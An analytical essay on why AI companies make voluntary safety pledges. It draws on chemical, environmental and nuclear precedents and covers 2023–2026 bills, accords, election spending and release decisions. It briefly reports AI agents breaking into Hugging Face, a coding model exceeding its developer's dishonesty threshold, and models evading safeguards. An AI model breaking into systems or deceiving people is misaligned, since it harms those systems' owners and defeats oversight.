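Sincere concern is the hardest motive to identify because a worried company may do everything that a calculating one would. Wildeford, in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, describes AI safety as a prisoner's dilemma, in which every company would be better off if all of them were careful, but each can gain an advantage by cutting corners. A company that wants to be careful without losing ground therefore has a good reason to want a law that binds everyone. If it supports a bill that would burden its competitors, critics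 can't tell from that alone whether it is sincere, since either motive could explain its support.

The motives are easier to tell apart by looking at what a company does when the law, the threat or the audience changes.

| Motive | What the company wants | What would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Heading off a law | No law, or a later or weaker one | It opposes bills that would make its own promises binding, and drops the promises when the bills fail |
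| Supplying the template | A law that matches its practice | It supports such a law but resists requirements that it doesn't already meet |
| Raising rivals' costs | A law that costs its rivals more | It accepts higher costs for itself, but loses interest if lawmakers exempt its rivals |
| Showing that compliance is affordable | A stricter law, once regulators know the cost | It complies early at real expense and gives regulators its cost figures |
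| Earning lighter scrutiny | Fewer inspections and penalties | It volunteers after trouble with a regulator, and inspections then fall |
| Sincere concern | Less harm | It keeps its promise after the threat has passed, and supports rules that cost it more than its rivals |

Some of these observations are ambiguous. A company might keep an old promise because dropping it would be embarrassing, or resist a new requirement because it is badly designed. One observation should therefore shift an outsider's view only a little, but a company's conduct across several bills can be quite informative.

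### A chemical industry programme without penalties

The American chemical industry started Responsible Care, one of the best-known voluntary safety programmes, in October 1989, five years after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* reports that favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990. Industry polls found that most people didn't distinguish one chemical company from another unless they lived within a few miles of a plant, so even a careful company could suffer for another's accident.

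Nash compared environmental codes across American trade associations and found that they had imposed codes only in industries that citizens and government thought untrustworthy, lacking in self-control or inherently unsafe. This fits the view that industries promise safety to pre-empt regulation. In the trade magazine *Chemical Processing*, Basta mentions the argument that Responsible Care, the chemical industry's initiative, began as a defensive action to head off "an avalanche of regulation", though he thinks its later development was remarkable whatever its origin.

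The Chemical Manufacturers Association made the programme a condition of membership. Its six codes contained more than 100 management practices but set no emissions targets. The pollution code, for example, required "ongoing reduction" without specifying an amount, and King and Lenox note that a company could have met it by using less office paper. Each company assessed its own progress every year and sent the association the results, signed by its chief executive. Nobody outside had to verify them. One of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel members, but had never done so for failing to meet the requirements.

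King and Lenox tested whether this worked using the Toxic Release Inventory, a federal database in which American factories have had to report their emissions since 1987. Their data covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies. In 1990, 130 of those companies were in the programme, and in 1996, 160 were. They weighted emissions by toxicity and compared each facility's emissions with the level expected for its size and industry.

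Larger companies, better-known companies and those that specialised in chemicals were more likely to be members. So were companies that polluted more than similar companies. Joining was therefore a poor sign of good environmental performance, and may have given polluters some cover. King and Lenox suggest that a shared standard can act as a "smoke screen" by making companies look alike, and as a kind of insurance, because a member that has an accident can say it was following accepted practice.

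Members of the programme improved no faster than non-members, and in the main comparison they improved more slowly, by about a ninth of a standard deviation a year. After the programme began, non-members' yearly rate of emissions reduction rose by about 11 percentage points, while members' rose by about 2. One possible reason is that the programme drew public attention to companies outside it.

The evidence that Responsible Care made its members worse is weak. When King and Lenox compared companies with their own past records, the negative effect was no longer statistically significant, partly because few companies joined or left during the study. Members might also have reported their emissions more fully than other companies. King and Lenox were more confident that the programme had not helped with toxic emissions, though they didn't measure accidents.

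The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade, so someone who looked only at the members' emissions could easily have credited the programme for the decline. The same mistake is possible with AI, because a company that has fewer failures after adopting a pledge may only be improving along with the rest of the industry.

By 2002 the chemical industry had replaced the programme's old codes and added a mandatory security programme with third-party verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). King wrote in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* that, according to a federal report, his research with Lenox played a direct role in helping the wider programme achieve its promise. He argued that effective programmes need outside pressure from campaigners or governments,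 impartial checks on compliance and a way to revise their rules.

### A government programme with possible rewards

In 1991, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) began inviting companies to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals from 1988 levels, by 33% by 1992 and by 50% by 1995. It invited 10,167 companies in total to join the programme, called 33/50, and 1,294 accepted. The targets were not enforceable, but participants had to file a plan, and more than 82% of them named specific reductions.

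Innes and Sam (2008), in *Voluntary Pollution Reductions and the Enforcement of Environmental Law*, studied who joined the programme and what they gained, comparing 165 participants with 160 manufacturers that had declined. In the two years before the programme, participants had averaged 13.5 inspections and the others 2.6. About 42% of participants had faced an enforcement action, compared with 10% of the others. Participants were much larger on average, which explains some of this gap. After adjusting for size and many other differences, Innes and Sam still estimated that a recent enforcement action made a company about 12 percentage points more likely to join.

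Regulators also seem to have treated participants more leniently afterwards. Innes and Sam estimated that by 1995 participation had reduced inspections by 26% or 37%, depending on the statistical model, and the likelihood of an enforcement action by 44%. The EPA had officially said that the programme was "enforcement neutral" and that participants would get no relief.

The unadjusted figures make the benefit look more modest. The share of participants' facilities that faced an enforcement action in a given year rose from 5.2% before the programme to 7.5% during it, while the share for non-participants rose from 6.1% to 10.6%. Participants therefore avoided only part of a general increase in enforcement. The estimated benefit also varied a lot from year to year, and was not statistically significant in 1993 or 1994. Innes and Sam allowed for each facility's earlier emissions and violations,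 but could not observe whether inspectors were deliberately rewarding participants or had found them easier to deal with.

Innes and Sam also found some support for pre-emption. After adjustment, companies were more likely to join if they operated in states with more Sierra Club members, where environmentalists were better placed to win new laws. Before adjustment, however, participants came from states with slightly fewer members on average. They found no sign that companies joined to attract environmentally minded customers. Few people would have known which companies had joined, since even researchers had trouble getting the names.

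It is less clear whether 33/50 reduced pollution. Innes and Sam estimated that it cut participants' emissions by over 45% of their 1990 level, mostly in the first year. They noted that one earlier study had put the effect below 19%, and another had found that it disappeared after accounting for general trends over time. But a company can earn lighter scrutiny even for a promise that changes little.

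### When voluntary practice helps lawmakers

Voluntary measures can also improve later laws. Wildeford argues that lawmakers find it hard to regulate a new technology in advance, and that testing a practice voluntarily gives them evidence that it will work. He cites the National Environmental Policy Act as a law that went wrong. It was meant to protect the environment, but he says its full reviews can take more than four or five years and have delayed clean energy projects. His example of success is aviation, where airlines adopted safety practices through their own associations and federal regulators later built on them.

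The nuclear industry's experience is also encouraging. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American nuclear operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects its members' plants. Joseph Rees, who wrote a book about INPO, concluded that it had been highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents.

However, the plants INPO inspected also answered to a federal regulator. King and Lenox report that INPO had twice passed its assessment of a plant to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which could then inspect the plant itself, and in one case the commission ordered a shutdown. Rees called the commission a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". INPO therefore supports the claim that companies can inspect each other effectively when someone else can punish them, but it is weaker evidence about what an industry will do before a regulator exists.

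A voluntary programme can both inform lawmakers and make a law seem less urgent. Lawmakers learn more if companies publish their results, including what the measures cost and where they failed. A company trying to prevent a law has reason to publish only the successes.

### What carries over to AI

AI companies share some of the chemical industry's problems. The hacks of 2026 involved models from four companies, so people might reasonably blame the whole industry. This gives each company a reason to worry about its rivals' safety, but also a reason to let those rivals pay for improving the industry's reputation. King and Lenox warn that a trade association can protect a shared reputation by working on public perception instead of the underlying problem.

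AI safety frameworks, like the Responsible Care codes, describe procedures. AI companies still largely choose their own danger thresholds and judge whether they have met them. Responsible Care's record is a reason to expect little from frameworks that only the companies themselves check. King and Lenox also note that antitrust rules often limit how far companies can punish each other for breaking a collective agreement. AI companies would face the same limits if they tried to enforce a joint promise without the government.

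Like nuclear power, frontier AI has few companies, which makes it easier for them to watch each other. But regulation reduced competition between nuclear operators, so they were less likely to lose business by being careful. AI companies compete for customers and investors, and a delay can help a rival. The United States also has no AI equivalent of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which can shut down plants, and California's fines are much less threatening than a shutdown.

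For the same reason, lighter scrutiny is probably a weaker motive in AI than it was in 33/50. American AI companies don't yet face routine inspections, though they may volunteer now to earn goodwill from a future regulator. Raising rivals' costs is a plausible motive, but it depends on whom a law covers. A rule that applied to every developer would burden small companies most, because they would spread the cost of audits over fewer sales. The proposed FRONTIER Act would exempt most of them through its high computing threshold, so the leading companies could use it only against each other.

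Outsiders also have much less data for checking AI companies' safety promises. King and Lenox could check Responsible Care because a separate law already required both members and non-members to report their emissions. They thought a similar study would be almost impossible in many industries. AI has no comparable record of how often models evade their safeguards, and California's incident reports can include only what companies have noticed.

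The collapse of the Austin Dam in 1911 killed 78 people and led to Pennsylvania's first dam safety law. Wildeford's main worry is that there may not always be time to learn from AI failures in this way, because a sufficiently serious one could be global and because models are improving faster than aviation did when its voluntary standards were developing. He therefore thinks governments may have to introduce binding rules earlier than they normally would, and accept a greater risk of getting them wrong.

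## What have AI companies said and done as laws approached?

In May 2023, Sam Altman told a US Senate committee that the government should license the most powerful AI models. In August 2024, OpenAI opposed a California safety bill, arguing that the federal government should regulate AI instead. The two positions are compatible, because Altman had asked for a federal law. But Congress had not passed one, so if the California bill failed, OpenAI would face no American law of that kind for the time being. A company's position on a specific measure, which would burden it, is therefore more informative than its general support for regulation.

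### The White House commitments

In July 2023, seven companies went to the White House and accepted the eight commitments in its *Voluntary AI Commitments*. They agreed to have testers attack their models, protect unreleased model weights, share information about dangers, reward outsiders who found flaws, help users recognise AI-generated sound and images, publish reports on new models, and research risks to society. The eighth commitment was to build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change, which they had commercial reasons to do anyway.

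Commitments that mentioned particular models covered only those more powerful overall than the company's best model at the time, so companies didn't have to test the models they were already selling. The text set no penalties, and some promises were only to "work toward" or "advance" something.

The companies intended the commitments to last "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". This could mean they saw the promises as a temporary measure until a law passed, or as a substitute for one. In a note to clients, *AI Leaders Commit to White House Supported Guidelines* (2023), the law firm Morrison Foerster said the commitments might guide future rules, or "perhaps forestall regulation" by making Congress less inclined to hurry.

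According to the same note, American legislators were not close to passing a national AI law. If so, heading off a law could have justified only a promise that required little of the companies.

The clause is also unclear about whose regulations would end the commitments. Congress has passed no comprehensive law, so the commitments still seem to be in force. But a company could argue that the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 already cover enough of the same issues. The clause also does not require the new rules to be as strict as the commitments they replace, so a company that found its commitments burdensome could gain from a weak law.

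### Two California bills

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in California in February 2024. The bill applied to models that cost more than $100 million to develop and required their developers to adopt safety and security protocols, as McKay explains in *Anthropic Signals Cautious Support for California's AI Bill*.

OpenAI said the bill would create an uncertain legal environment, according to a Reuters report in ThePrint. Google and Meta also wrote to Wiener with concerns, and Meta said the bill threatened to make California unfavourable to AI development. All three companies had promised at the White House to test their models for dangerous capabilities, and the bill would have imposed a similar duty, with penalties for breaking it. If the companies had made that promise in order to avoid a law, we would expect them to oppose the bill. But their opposition doesn't prove that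 motive, because the bill also contained duties they had never accepted, such as being able to shut a model down.

In July 2024, Anthropic offered to support the bill if legislators amended it. It wanted the state to focus on penalising companies after a catastrophe and do less to police their precautions beforehand. Legislators accepted some of these changes. In a letter to Governor Gavin Newsom on 21 August, Anthropic (2024) described the amended bill as "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill". The company thought the bill's benefits now "likely outweigh" its costs, but said it was not certain.

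Anthropic gave up little by offering this support, because it came late, was hedged and followed changes the company had requested. Still, its main competitors offered less. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, also said California should probably pass the bill, although it would have applied to his own company.

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected that it singled out the most expensive models whether or not anyone used them in risky settings. A year later he signed Wiener's follow-up bill, SB 53, which required much less.

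| | SB 1047, as passed in 2024 | SB 53, as signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Required, with a duty to take reasonable care | Companies must publish a framework and follow it |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Not required |
| Reporting serious incidents | Within 72 hours | Usually within 15 days |
| Largest penalty | For a first violation that causes harm, 10% of the cost of the computing used in training | $1 million per violation |

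For a model trained with $100 million of computing, the first bill's penalty could have reached $10 million, ten times the maximum under SB 53.

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 three weeks before Newsom signed it. The company said it would have preferred a federal rule, but that the bill would formalise what it and other leading developers already did. Anthropic may well have thought this a good law, but endorsing it was not much of a sacrifice, since by the company's own account the law would require little new from it.

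In August 2025, OpenAI asked Newsom to treat a developer as complying with California's rules if it had signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. Meta called SB 53 a positive step once it was law. Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group partly funded by Google, had lobbied against it. The industry was less hostile to SB 53 than to SB 1047, but SB 53 was also much easier to comply with, so the change in tone is weak evidence that the companies had come to favor regulation more.

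### The European code

The European Commission published the code on 10 July 2025, only a month before OpenAI cited it to Newsom. The code is meant to turn the AI Act's broad duties for general-purpose models into specific steps, and has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signing is voluntary, but companies have to obey the Act either way.

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed the whole code, though Google warned that the Act and the code could slow the development of AI in Europe. Meta refused to sign. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and objected to the copyright provisions in particular.

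Companies that signed took on extra work, including sending the Commission reports on their most capable models. In return, the Commission offered them a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty, so a company not especially concerned about safety could have signed hoping for easier supervision.

xAI's partial signature gives outsiders a little more information, because it separated safety from the rest. The company accepted the duties about catastrophic risk and declined those about what it trains on and what it discloses. Meta's refusal is harder to interpret, since it rejected all three chapters together and gave reasons that could apply to any of them.

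Meta has to show by other means that it complies with the Act, and xAI has to do the same for transparency and copyright. The Commission can now fine developers, so refusing to sign may prove expensive if the Commission finds those means inadequate.

### Calls for binding rules, and a voluntary accord

By the middle of 2026, Anthropic was asking for much more than SB 53 requires. In June, Amodei proposed requiring outside auditors to test AI systems and letting governments block the release of those that fail safety standards, according to the Hindustan Times' *Why Anthropic doubled its AI policy funding to $40 million*. Two years earlier, Anthropic had wanted California to intervene less before any harm occurred. The company now says the most powerful models are advancing so fast that "transparency alone is insufficient", as quoted in PYMNTS' *Anthropic Gives $40 Million to AI Regulation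 Group* (2026). That explanation is plausible, but Anthropic had also become much larger, so audits would take a smaller share of its revenue.

On 9 September, OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules. Three days later, Amodei published the first part of *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he asked for embedded evaluators, coordination between companies and international cooperation. Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace itself. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns.

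Experts and former government evaluators told the Associated Press that the companies seemed to be seeking public favour and trying to set the terms of their own oversight. In the same report, published by ABC News, an OpenAI spokesperson responded that the company had recently paused training of its most advanced models. Such a pause costs money whatever Congress does. But OpenAI called for regulation less than two months after disclosing that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, when it had an obvious reason to look responsible.

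Companies also risked little by supporting a mandatory law in September, because it was unlikely to pass. President Trump had dismissed talk of AI's risks to humanity as a "HOAX" designed to help China. The Democratic victories in November may have made a law more likely, so continued support for the same law in 2027 would be better evidence that a company wants it.

On September 29, Trump and the heads of six companies signed a voluntary accord on "super intelligence" that covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. The White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026).

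Lyon argues that a government may turn to a voluntary environmental agreement when it can't, or won't, pass something stronger, and the argument fits this case quite well. The accord could show that the administration was responding to the year's hacks without regulating anyone, and that the companies had accepted oversight. Amodei and Altman had already asked for more than the accord contains.

The accord originally had few public details, but on 3 December the White House announced deadlines after meeting the signatories. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists them:

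- By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team, hire an external auditor to monitor model safety, and announce a process for stopping models from accessing other systems in unexpected ways.
- By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for its controls. It will also "aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review its compliance.

These dates make the accord easier to check than most of the 2023 commitments. However, the announcement mentions no penalty for missing a deadline, and the standards it refers to are the companies' *internal* ones, which they could make lenient. A careless company could meet every deadline by hiring an undemanding auditor. Outsiders will learn more if the auditors publish their findings.

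### Money in the midterms

Company money also went into the 2026 elections through two networks of super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums. One of them, Leading the Future, started in August 2025 with backing from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, whose firm has a stake in OpenAI. It favours a single national approach to AI regulation, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026). Its affiliated nonprofit has urged Congress to adopt a White House framework that would override state AI laws, Common Dreams reports in *Watchdog's Online Tracker Shows Which Candidates Are Being Showered*.

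Two former members of Congress launched the rival network, Public First, to support candidates who want stricter rules. Anthropic has given $40 million to Public First Action, the network's nonprofit arm.

The figures below come from *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (Scripps News, 2026), which reviewed election filings before the vote, and *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (Bloomberg, via NDTV Profit), which was published after it.

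| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Light federal regulation | Stricter oversight |
| Raised before the election | $125 million | $80 million, half of it from Anthropic |
| Spent on the midterms | At least $54 million | Over $63 million, by its own count |
| Candidates elected | 41 of 48, with two races still uncalled | 10 of 17 |

The success rates are weak evidence of which message voters preferred, partly because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) analysed election filings in late October and found that only 5% of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future also planned advertisements on subjects such as immigration and the economy, sometimes without mentioning AI.

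The most expensive fight was over Alex Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act and ran for Congress in a Democratic primary in June. Sledge counts $21.3 million from the two networks in that race. Bloomberg's figures add up to $23 million: $15 million from Public First to support Bores and $8 million from Leading the Future to oppose him. Bores lost, although Public First, which wanted more regulation, spent nearly twice as much.

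His defeat didn't settle the argument. Wiener, who wrote both California bills, won a seat in Congress in November with help from Public First. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertising that supported Byron Donalds, the incoming governor of Florida, who then came out in favour of state AI regulation. Bloomberg points out that access to lawmakers can still help opponents of regulation, because blocking a bill in Congress is much easier than passing one.

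#### Whose money was it?

OpenAI and Anthropic both emphasise that they are independent of the super PACs. But according to the Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026), OpenAI's global policy chief reportedly helped conceive Leading the Future. Brockman and his wife gave it $25 million, and he withdrew a planned second donation of the same size after many OpenAI employees objected to the campaign against Bores.

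This money was Brockman's, so it isn't conclusive evidence of OpenAI's position. It is also compatible with OpenAI's call for national rules in September, because Leading the Future wants them too. The important questions are how strict those rules would be and whether states could add to them.

Anthropic's donations came from the company itself. Anthropic (2026) says that both were for public education and policy work and "cannot be used to influence the election of any candidate". In February, Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) had described the first donation as money for a group that was backing congressional candidates. Both descriptions can be right, because the group, Public First Action, supports committees that give to candidates.

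The restriction also has a limited effect, because a donation for education can free up other money for elections. Suppose a group has $40 million from other donors and would split it equally between education and elections. If a company gives it $40 million for education alone, the group can move all of the other money into elections. Election spending rises from $20 million to $40 million, although none of the company's money is spent on elections. It is unknown whether Public First Action did this.

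Amodei also gave $1 million of his own to the Public First super PAC, which could spend it on campaigns, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026). Several Anthropic employees together gave another $2.15 million in the same quarter.

Meta concentrated its political spending on the states, where legislators had been passing AI laws. By February it had announced $20 million for a super PAC in California and $45 million for another that works on state-level contests. If Meta spent all of it, the $65 million total would slightly exceed what either network reported spending on the midterms.

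In *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026), the Campaign Legal Center, which advocates tighter campaign finance rules, counted more than $180 million in political spending from AI developers, their executives and investors. The Center treats all of it as one industry buying influence. Its objection to the scale of the spending is fair, but the two largest spending networks often paid to defeat each other's candidates.

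### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A government can also punish a company for its safety position. Anthropic had a $200 million contract with the Pentagon and was the first frontier developer to deploy models on classified government networks. It refused to let the government use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon insisted on "all lawful uses". Anthropic later said in a court petition that it had agreed to drop every other restriction, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*.

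According to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026), Trump and Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, announced on 27 February 2026 that they intended to remove Anthropic from the federal supply chain. On 3 March, Hegseth formally found that Claude was a supply chain risk. The Pentagon ordered Anthropic's products removed from its systems within 180 days and barred contractors from using them on Pentagon work.

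The government relied on two different laws, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court. It won one case and lost the other.

| | Federal district court, California | Court of Appeals, D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Who can create a risk | "An adversary" engaged in sabotage or subversion | "Any person" who may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
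| Ruling | 27 August 2026: designation set aside | 25 September 2026: designation upheld, 2–1 |
| Was it retaliation for speech? | Yes | No, Anthropic had refused an essential contract term |

In California, Judge Rita Lin held that enforcing usage restrictions in good faith did not make Anthropic an adversary. She also found that the government had unconstitutionally punished the company for speaking publicly about AI policy, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

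The D.C. Circuit applied the broader law. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that Anthropic, whatever its motive, had manipulated Claude by training restrictions into it. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, he thought the Pentagon could reasonably worry that a critical defence system might "fail to engage". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had meant the law for threats such as foreign sabotage, not for an American company that openly built safety restrictions into its products.

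Under the majority's reasoning, the government had more reason to fear Anthropic's limits because the company could enforce them, and a company that wrote the same limits into a contract and then ignored them would have posed less risk. This is awkward for safety commitments, since outsiders usually want developers to build their promises into the product.

In October, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider a ruling that it said leaves American companies open to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). A Trump-aligned think tank urged the court to refuse, citing Anthropic's own statements about the threats that frontier models pose (Foretek, 2026, *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*). The administration also opposed a rehearing in a filing on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds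 Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Anthropic's exclusion from Pentagon work was still in force then.

Anthropic says it has lost billions of dollars in business, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* (2026), but no court has established that figure. The D.C. Circuit described the company's risk as "relatively contained" when it refused to suspend the designation in April, according to MeriTalk's *Federal Court Denies Anthropic’s Bid to Temporarily Block DOD Blacklisting*. Investors bought Anthropic's shares in November even though its prospectus warns that customers may delay purchases or stay away, as summarised in Nolan's *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026).

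The refusal is some of the best evidence in these episodes that Anthropic will accept losses to keep a commitment. It may not have foreseen the designation in February, but it has kept its position since learning the consequences. Giving way would also have hurt the company, because some of its staff and customers probably chose Anthropic for limits like these. A company can be firm about how the military uses its models but careless about how it tests them, so the dispute is much weaker evidence of whether Anthropic will keep its other promises.

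### Which motives fit?

Meta's conduct mostly fits a company that wants to avoid binding rules. It opposed SB 1047, refused to sign the European code and set aside money for state elections. It has signed both White House agreements, but it can't be fined for breaking either. But it has made fewer demanding promises than its competitors, so it seems to rely more on opposing laws directly than on preventing them with voluntary measures. It praised SB 53 only after the bill had become law.

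There is less evidence about Google's motives. It objected to SB 1047, signed the European code with a warning, and joined both White House agreements. Google may dislike new rules but want good relations with regulators, or it may accept regulation and object to bad drafting. The amendments it has requested in private would help show which is true.

Sincere concern and an interest in raising rivals' costs could each explain xAI's positions. Musk supported SB 1047 when OpenAI was well ahead of his company, which fits the second motive, but he has also warned about AI for years. xAI's acceptance of the European safety chapter fits sincere concern as well, though its release of a coding model that exceeded the company's own threshold for dishonesty does not. Musk was the election's largest donor, at more than $445 million according to The Straits Times' *US midterms*, but his biggest spending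 was on a Senate race in Texas, which is weak evidence of his views on AI law.

OpenAI has consistently preferred federal rules to state ones. Its request that California accept the European code suggests it wanted the law to match what it was already doing. Brockman's donations fit an attempt to prevent stricter laws, though the employees who objected evidently didn't share that aim. The company's September call for mandatory rules could reflect real alarm after the Hugging Face attack, or an effort to repair its reputation. The two versions of the FRONTIER Act offer a good test of its motives. OpenAI has reason to support the revised version, which leaves stricter state laws standing, if it wants strong national rules, but it will prefer the original if it mainly wants to avoid state laws.

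Anthropic behaves more like a sincerely worried company than its competitors do. It has asked for stricter rules as its business has grown, and it has lost government work over a restriction that none of its rivals had to match. Critics say it wants regulation to hinder competition, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report relayed by PYMNTS, while Anthropic says its concern is sincere. Most of the laws it has supported don't show who is right, because they would formalise its existing practice or apply to its rivals as well.

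A binding limit on AI systems that improve their successors would be more revealing. Amodei says he wants one, and Anthropic says in its prospectus that its models write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly do its research. A strict limit could therefore hurt Anthropic badly. Until he proposes a number, nobody can tell whether it would hurt Anthropic more than OpenAI.

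## Is "too dangerous to release" a warning or an advertisement?

In February 2019, OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 but withheld the full version because it was worried about misuse. Anthropic did much the same with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Both times, critics suspected that the company was using the warning to make its model sound impressive. The two companies made different claims and offered very different evidence, so Mythos was not a repeat of GPT-2, even though Dario Amodei was an executive at OpenAI in the first case and ran Anthropic in the second.

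### How OpenAI released GPT-2

GPT-2 had about 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. OpenAI trained it only to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages, and found that it could continue many openings with a page of plausible prose. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) warned that people might use such models to write misleading news, impersonate others online, or automate spam and phishing. OpenAI therefore released a much smaller version and withheld the full model.

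The announcement was more hesitant than its reputation suggests, and didn't use the phrase "too dangerous to release". OpenAI called the decision an experiment, said it was "not sure that it is the right decision today" and promised to discuss it again in six months. It also listed the model's failings, such as describing fires burning under water. OpenAI knew some other researchers could reproduce the model. It hoped only to limit who had such a model at first and give the field time to discuss what developers should publish.

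OpenAI's handling of the launch gave critics some reason for suspicion. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*, recalls that the company gave selected news outlets limited access to a demo. Many academic researchers thought its claims about misuse were overblown or disingenuous, and some wondered whether the launch was a publicity stunt. OpenAI ended its discussion of the policy implications by inviting readers to apply for jobs there.

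It then released the model in four steps:

| Date in 2019 | Parameters in the newly released version | Share of the full model |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 8% |
| May | 355 million | 23% |
| August | 774 million | 50% |
| November | 1,558 million | 100% |

OpenAI did not announce this schedule at the start. MIT Technology Review describes the "staged release" as a revision the company made in May.

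OpenAI gathered evidence both for and against withholding GPT-2. By August, it had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated the model, so withholding it was becoming less useful. But research at Cornell University suggested that the model's text could fool people. OpenAI reported that 72% of participants in one group judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real articles from the *New York Times*. A person had helped to select the GPT-2 samples, as a propagandist might. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute also showed that extremists could adapt the model to produce propaganda.

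When OpenAI released the full model in November, it said people found its text only slightly more credible than text from the version already available, rating it 6.91 out of 10 against 6.72. It also said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", though it acknowledged that it could not know of every threat. Other developers had released larger models since August.

In 2025, OpenAI wrote in *How we think about safety and alignment* that it had treated GPT-2 with "outsized caution" relative to the model's apparent power. It attributed this to its earlier belief that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at every cognitive task, would arrive in one sudden jump.

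Miles Brundage, who helped plan the GPT-2 release and later headed OpenAI's policy research, rejected that account. He wrote on X that none of the caution had depended on expecting a sudden jump. He thought the gradual release already followed OpenAI's current approach, iterative deployment, in which a company releases a system, learns from its use and adjusts. He worried that the new version of events would teach people to dismiss safety concerns until they had overwhelming evidence of imminent danger.

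OpenAI mentioned no sudden jump in its 2019 announcement, which supports Brundage. But OpenAI didn't settle on a staged release until three months later, so the approach was probably less deliberate than he remembers. Altman (2026) combined the two views in *Our principles*, calling the fear about GPT-2 "a misplaced worry" but crediting it with leading OpenAI to iterative deployment.

The lack of visible misuse is fairly good evidence that OpenAI overestimated the danger of this model, but much weaker evidence that the company was insincere. Its staff said at the time that they might be wrong, and a reasonable precaution can later prove unnecessary.

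### How Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview

Anthropic said in *Project Glasswing*, published on 7 April 2026, that AI models could now surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. It said it did not plan to make its model Mythos Preview generally available. Instead, it gave access to 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, so that they could find and fix flaws in their own systems before attackers had similar tools. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access.

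Anthropic promised these organisations up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. After the credits ran out, participants would pay $25 per million tokens (pieces of text) sent to the model and $125 per million it produced. The programme gave defenders free help but also introduced a new product to some very large potential customers.

OpenAI had mostly relied on samples of text and predictions about how people might use them, whereas Anthropic could point to particular software flaws. It said Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious ones, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and it described three that the software's maintainers had already fixed. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another had been in the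 video software FFmpeg for 16 years, on a line of code that automated tools had run five million times without detecting it. The model had also combined several flaws in Linux to take complete control of a machine.

For many of the flaws that were still unfixed, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash of its notes, a kind of digital fingerprint. Once a fix exists, Anthropic can publish the notes and anyone can check that they match the hash. This stops the company from inventing a discovery afterwards. Until it publishes the notes, outsiders can't use the hash to judge how serious the flaw is, or whether it exists.

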